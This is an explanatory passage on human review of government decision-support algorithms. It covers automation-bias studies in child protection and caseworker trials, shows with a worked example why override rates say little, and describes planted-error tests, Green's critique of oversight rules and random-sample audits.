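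The teams also did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that the tool saved them from searching for a family's history, so they could discuss what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that people with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They relied on simulation for this estimate because the county could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide. The trial measured outcomes for children, so it does not show how many wrong scores the teams noticed.

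### Why the results differ

The most important difference is probably what people could check the software's output against. The Allegheny staff heard the call and had access to the original records, so they could still find earlier referrals in the database if a faulty query reported none. The Los Angeles caseworkers had only their memory. A head of unit who reads a program's summary of a housing claim, but not the lease, is closer to the caseworkers' position.

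De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the Allegheny staff had learned to assess reports before they had the tool, and wonder whether newer staff would do as well. They also suggest that showing the score without an explanation may have helped, because staff given a convenient list of reasons might not have opened the records.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports the point about experience. It counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks from their own work, whereas five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had little reason to check the advice carefully.

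*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. When the AI gave wrong advice on an easy item, cadets had an estimated 8 per cent chance of following it, compared with 18 per cent for members of the public. The difference may come from the academy's training or from how it selects students.

Time pressure and complex tasks tend to make people rely more on software, according to studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues review. But the teams in the randomised trial also had only minutes per family. One person looked up records while another took notes, which an official working alone cannot do.

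Disagreeing with the software can also create extra work. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a decision-support tool for caseworkers. A member of a civil society group suggested that caseworkers short of time might accept its recommendation to avoid writing a justification that quality assurance staff would check. Nobody measured this, but it is a plausible side effect of a rule meant to prevent careless overrides. In Allegheny, the extra step applied only to decisions not to investigate, which could partly explain why so many wrongly flagged families still got a visit.

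Reviewers also differ in ways that averages don't show. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that some judges outperform the software's recommendations while others do worse by departing from them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A test with loan officers in Milan is therefore fairly weak evidence of how visa officers in Ankara would perform.

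### Three offices with the same override rate

Authorities often defend human review by citing how often staff override the software. This figure is easy to collect but is weak evidence that the review works. Suppose three offices each handle 10,000 cases and override 2 per cent of the outputs.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Wrong outputs that staff correct | 200 | 200 | 0 |
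| Correct outputs that staff override | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Total overrides | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 0 | 1,800 | 400 |

In office A, the tool errs in 2 per cent of cases and staff catch every error. In office B, it errs in 20 per cent of cases and staff catch a tenth of the errors. In office C, the tool errs in 2 per cent of cases, as in A, but staff override it in the wrong cases and double the number of errors.

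The override rate depends on three unknown quantities. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those that staff catch, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they override, then:

override rate = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*

Many combinations of *e*, *c* and *f* give an override rate of 2 per cent, so an office cannot use that rate alone to calculate the share of decisions that are wrong after review. If staff correct the errors they catch, that share is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

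If the override rate falls from 5 per cent to 2 per cent after an update, the tool may have improved or staff may have stopped checking its output. A high override rate is not necessarily a sign of failure. The child protection teams often declined to investigate children with high scores, and children still did better when the teams had the tool.

### Tests with planted errors

An office can measure *c* directly by planting errors, essentially as researchers did in the Los Angeles trial. The office takes closed files whose correct outcome several experienced people have agreed on, changes the software's output in some of them, and mixes them all into the normal queue. Staff know that tests happen but not which files are tests. The office must stop any test decision before it reaches a real person. Some test files should have correct outputs, because somebody who rejects everything would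 catch every planted error.

Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of the rate at which staff catch them. If staff catch 14 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 48 to 85 per cent. If they catch 140 out of 200, the range narrows to roughly 63 to 76 per cent.

The errors must also resemble real ones. Staff who notice a negative income may still miss that an adult son listed in the household moved out in April. The Los Angeles trial does this well because it used questions that language models had actually answered wrongly. Its error rates were less realistic. Some participants saw wrong suggestions for almost half the questions, whereas an official whose tool errs once in 50 cases may stop expecting errors. Officials who review airline passenger matches have the opposite experience, because most of the matches they see are false.

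In office B, a planted-error test would show that staff catch about 10 per cent of errors. If staff rarely override correct outputs, the manager can divide the 2 per cent override rate by this catch rate to estimate that the tool errs in about 20 per cent of cases.

The test cannot find an error that nobody thinks to plant. If Robodebt's managers had believed that averaging a year's wages was a valid way to establish a debt, they would have counted an averaged debt as correct and marked down any official who rejected it.

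### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting a wrong prediction. The policies therefore create a false sense of security, which lets governments adopt tools that would otherwise look too flawed to use. When a tool fails, the blame falls on the front-line official rather than on those who bought or built it.

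*Man and machine* summarises a 2019 experimental study by Green and Yiling Chen. In it, people who saw an algorithm's recommendation predicted more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone.

Australian aged care offers some support for the argument about false security. The prospect of a human making the final decision reassured the consultants who reviewed the tool's trial data, but the government introduced the tool without that step.

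The Allegheny findings give good reason to think the claim about human ability is too general, but this helps only agencies that can reproduce the conditions there, including access to original records and experienced staff. Green would allow human oversight if agencies first justified using the algorithm and showed evidence that the proposed oversight works, with the public able to review their case. The Allegheny findings are compatible with that proposal because they are the sort of evidence an agency would have to produce.

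Officials also make mistakes without software. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44 per cent of US food-aid denials are incorrect. A flawed tool with imperfect review could produce fewer errors, but an agency would need to measure error rates with and without the tool to know.

Defenders of oversight also say that it is meant to do more than catch errors. A person can be held responsible for a decision, and can listen to circumstances that the program has no field for. An official who rarely finds a calculation error may still understand why losing three months' allowance would cause Rosa Dekker hardship. This seems right, although it doesn't ensure that the calculation is correct. A law that requires a human for this purpose should give that person discretion to act on what they hear, and should rely on other checks for the arithmetic.

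### Before deployment, during a case and after the output

Checks at these three points find different errors. A statistical audit is an alternative to checking every file. Auditors draw a random sample of cases and decide each one again to estimate how often the authority gets it wrong.

| Check | Errors it can find | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment, on past cases with known answers | A wrong rule, a coding mistake, higher error rates for one group | Faults in live data, or in a later version |
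| During a case, by an official with the evidence | A wrong fact about this person, unusual circumstances | A slight bias across many cases |
| After the output, before sending it or on complaint | A result that contradicts the file, a mistake the person can point out | Evidence that never reached the file, errors affecting people who do not complain |
| Random sample, decided again from scratch | How common errors are and whom they affect | Rare errors, and errors in files outside the sample |

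A test before deployment could have found that the Commission's generic model gave men higher grades. An official choosing between two applicants would have trouble noticing this, because any single choice might have a good explanation. But such a test could easily have missed the Allegheny fault, which occurred when the system queried live data. An official who knows the case has a better chance of catching that kind of error.

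Checking results afterwards works best if the reviewer has new information, such as a letter from the applicant. If the reviewer sees only the file and the proposed result, an omission from the file will affect both.

Auditors could quickly tell the three offices apart by checking a random sample of final decisions. In a sample of 300, they would expect to find no errors in office A, about 54 in office B and about 12 in office C. At an hour per file, the audit would take 300 hours. Reviewing all 10,000 files for five minutes each would take more than 800 hours and probably reveal much less.

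The auditors should decide each case before they see the software's output, because automation bias can affect them too. They may also need to collect evidence, such as the payslips missing from many Robodebt files. Magesh and colleagues mention that state and federal teams in the United States already audit a random sample of unemployment-benefit decisions every quarter. The method therefore fits ordinary benefits work.

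Sampling is poor at finding rare errors. A sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error if 1 per cent of decisions are wrong, but only about a 3 per cent chance if one in 10,000 is. An audit by sampling also corrects only the files in the sample. In office B, about 1,750 other people would still have wrong decisions. To help them, the office would have to find the cause and reopen similar cases.

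In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI systems for quality, fairness and accuracy according to set standards. Agencies would keep a dossier on each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions, and a significant change to a model could require a new public procedure. Agencies could reuse one evaluation across many decisions, which would save work for them and the courts.

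The proposal would give agencies a strong reason to collect the evidence that Green wants. But an audit could also create the same false sense of security that he attributes to human oversight, especially if the agency chose the standards or tested only an earlier version. Even a good audit describes a group of decisions, so if it finds that 98 per cent are correct, a court still has to read Dekker's lease to find out whether the decision in her case was correct.
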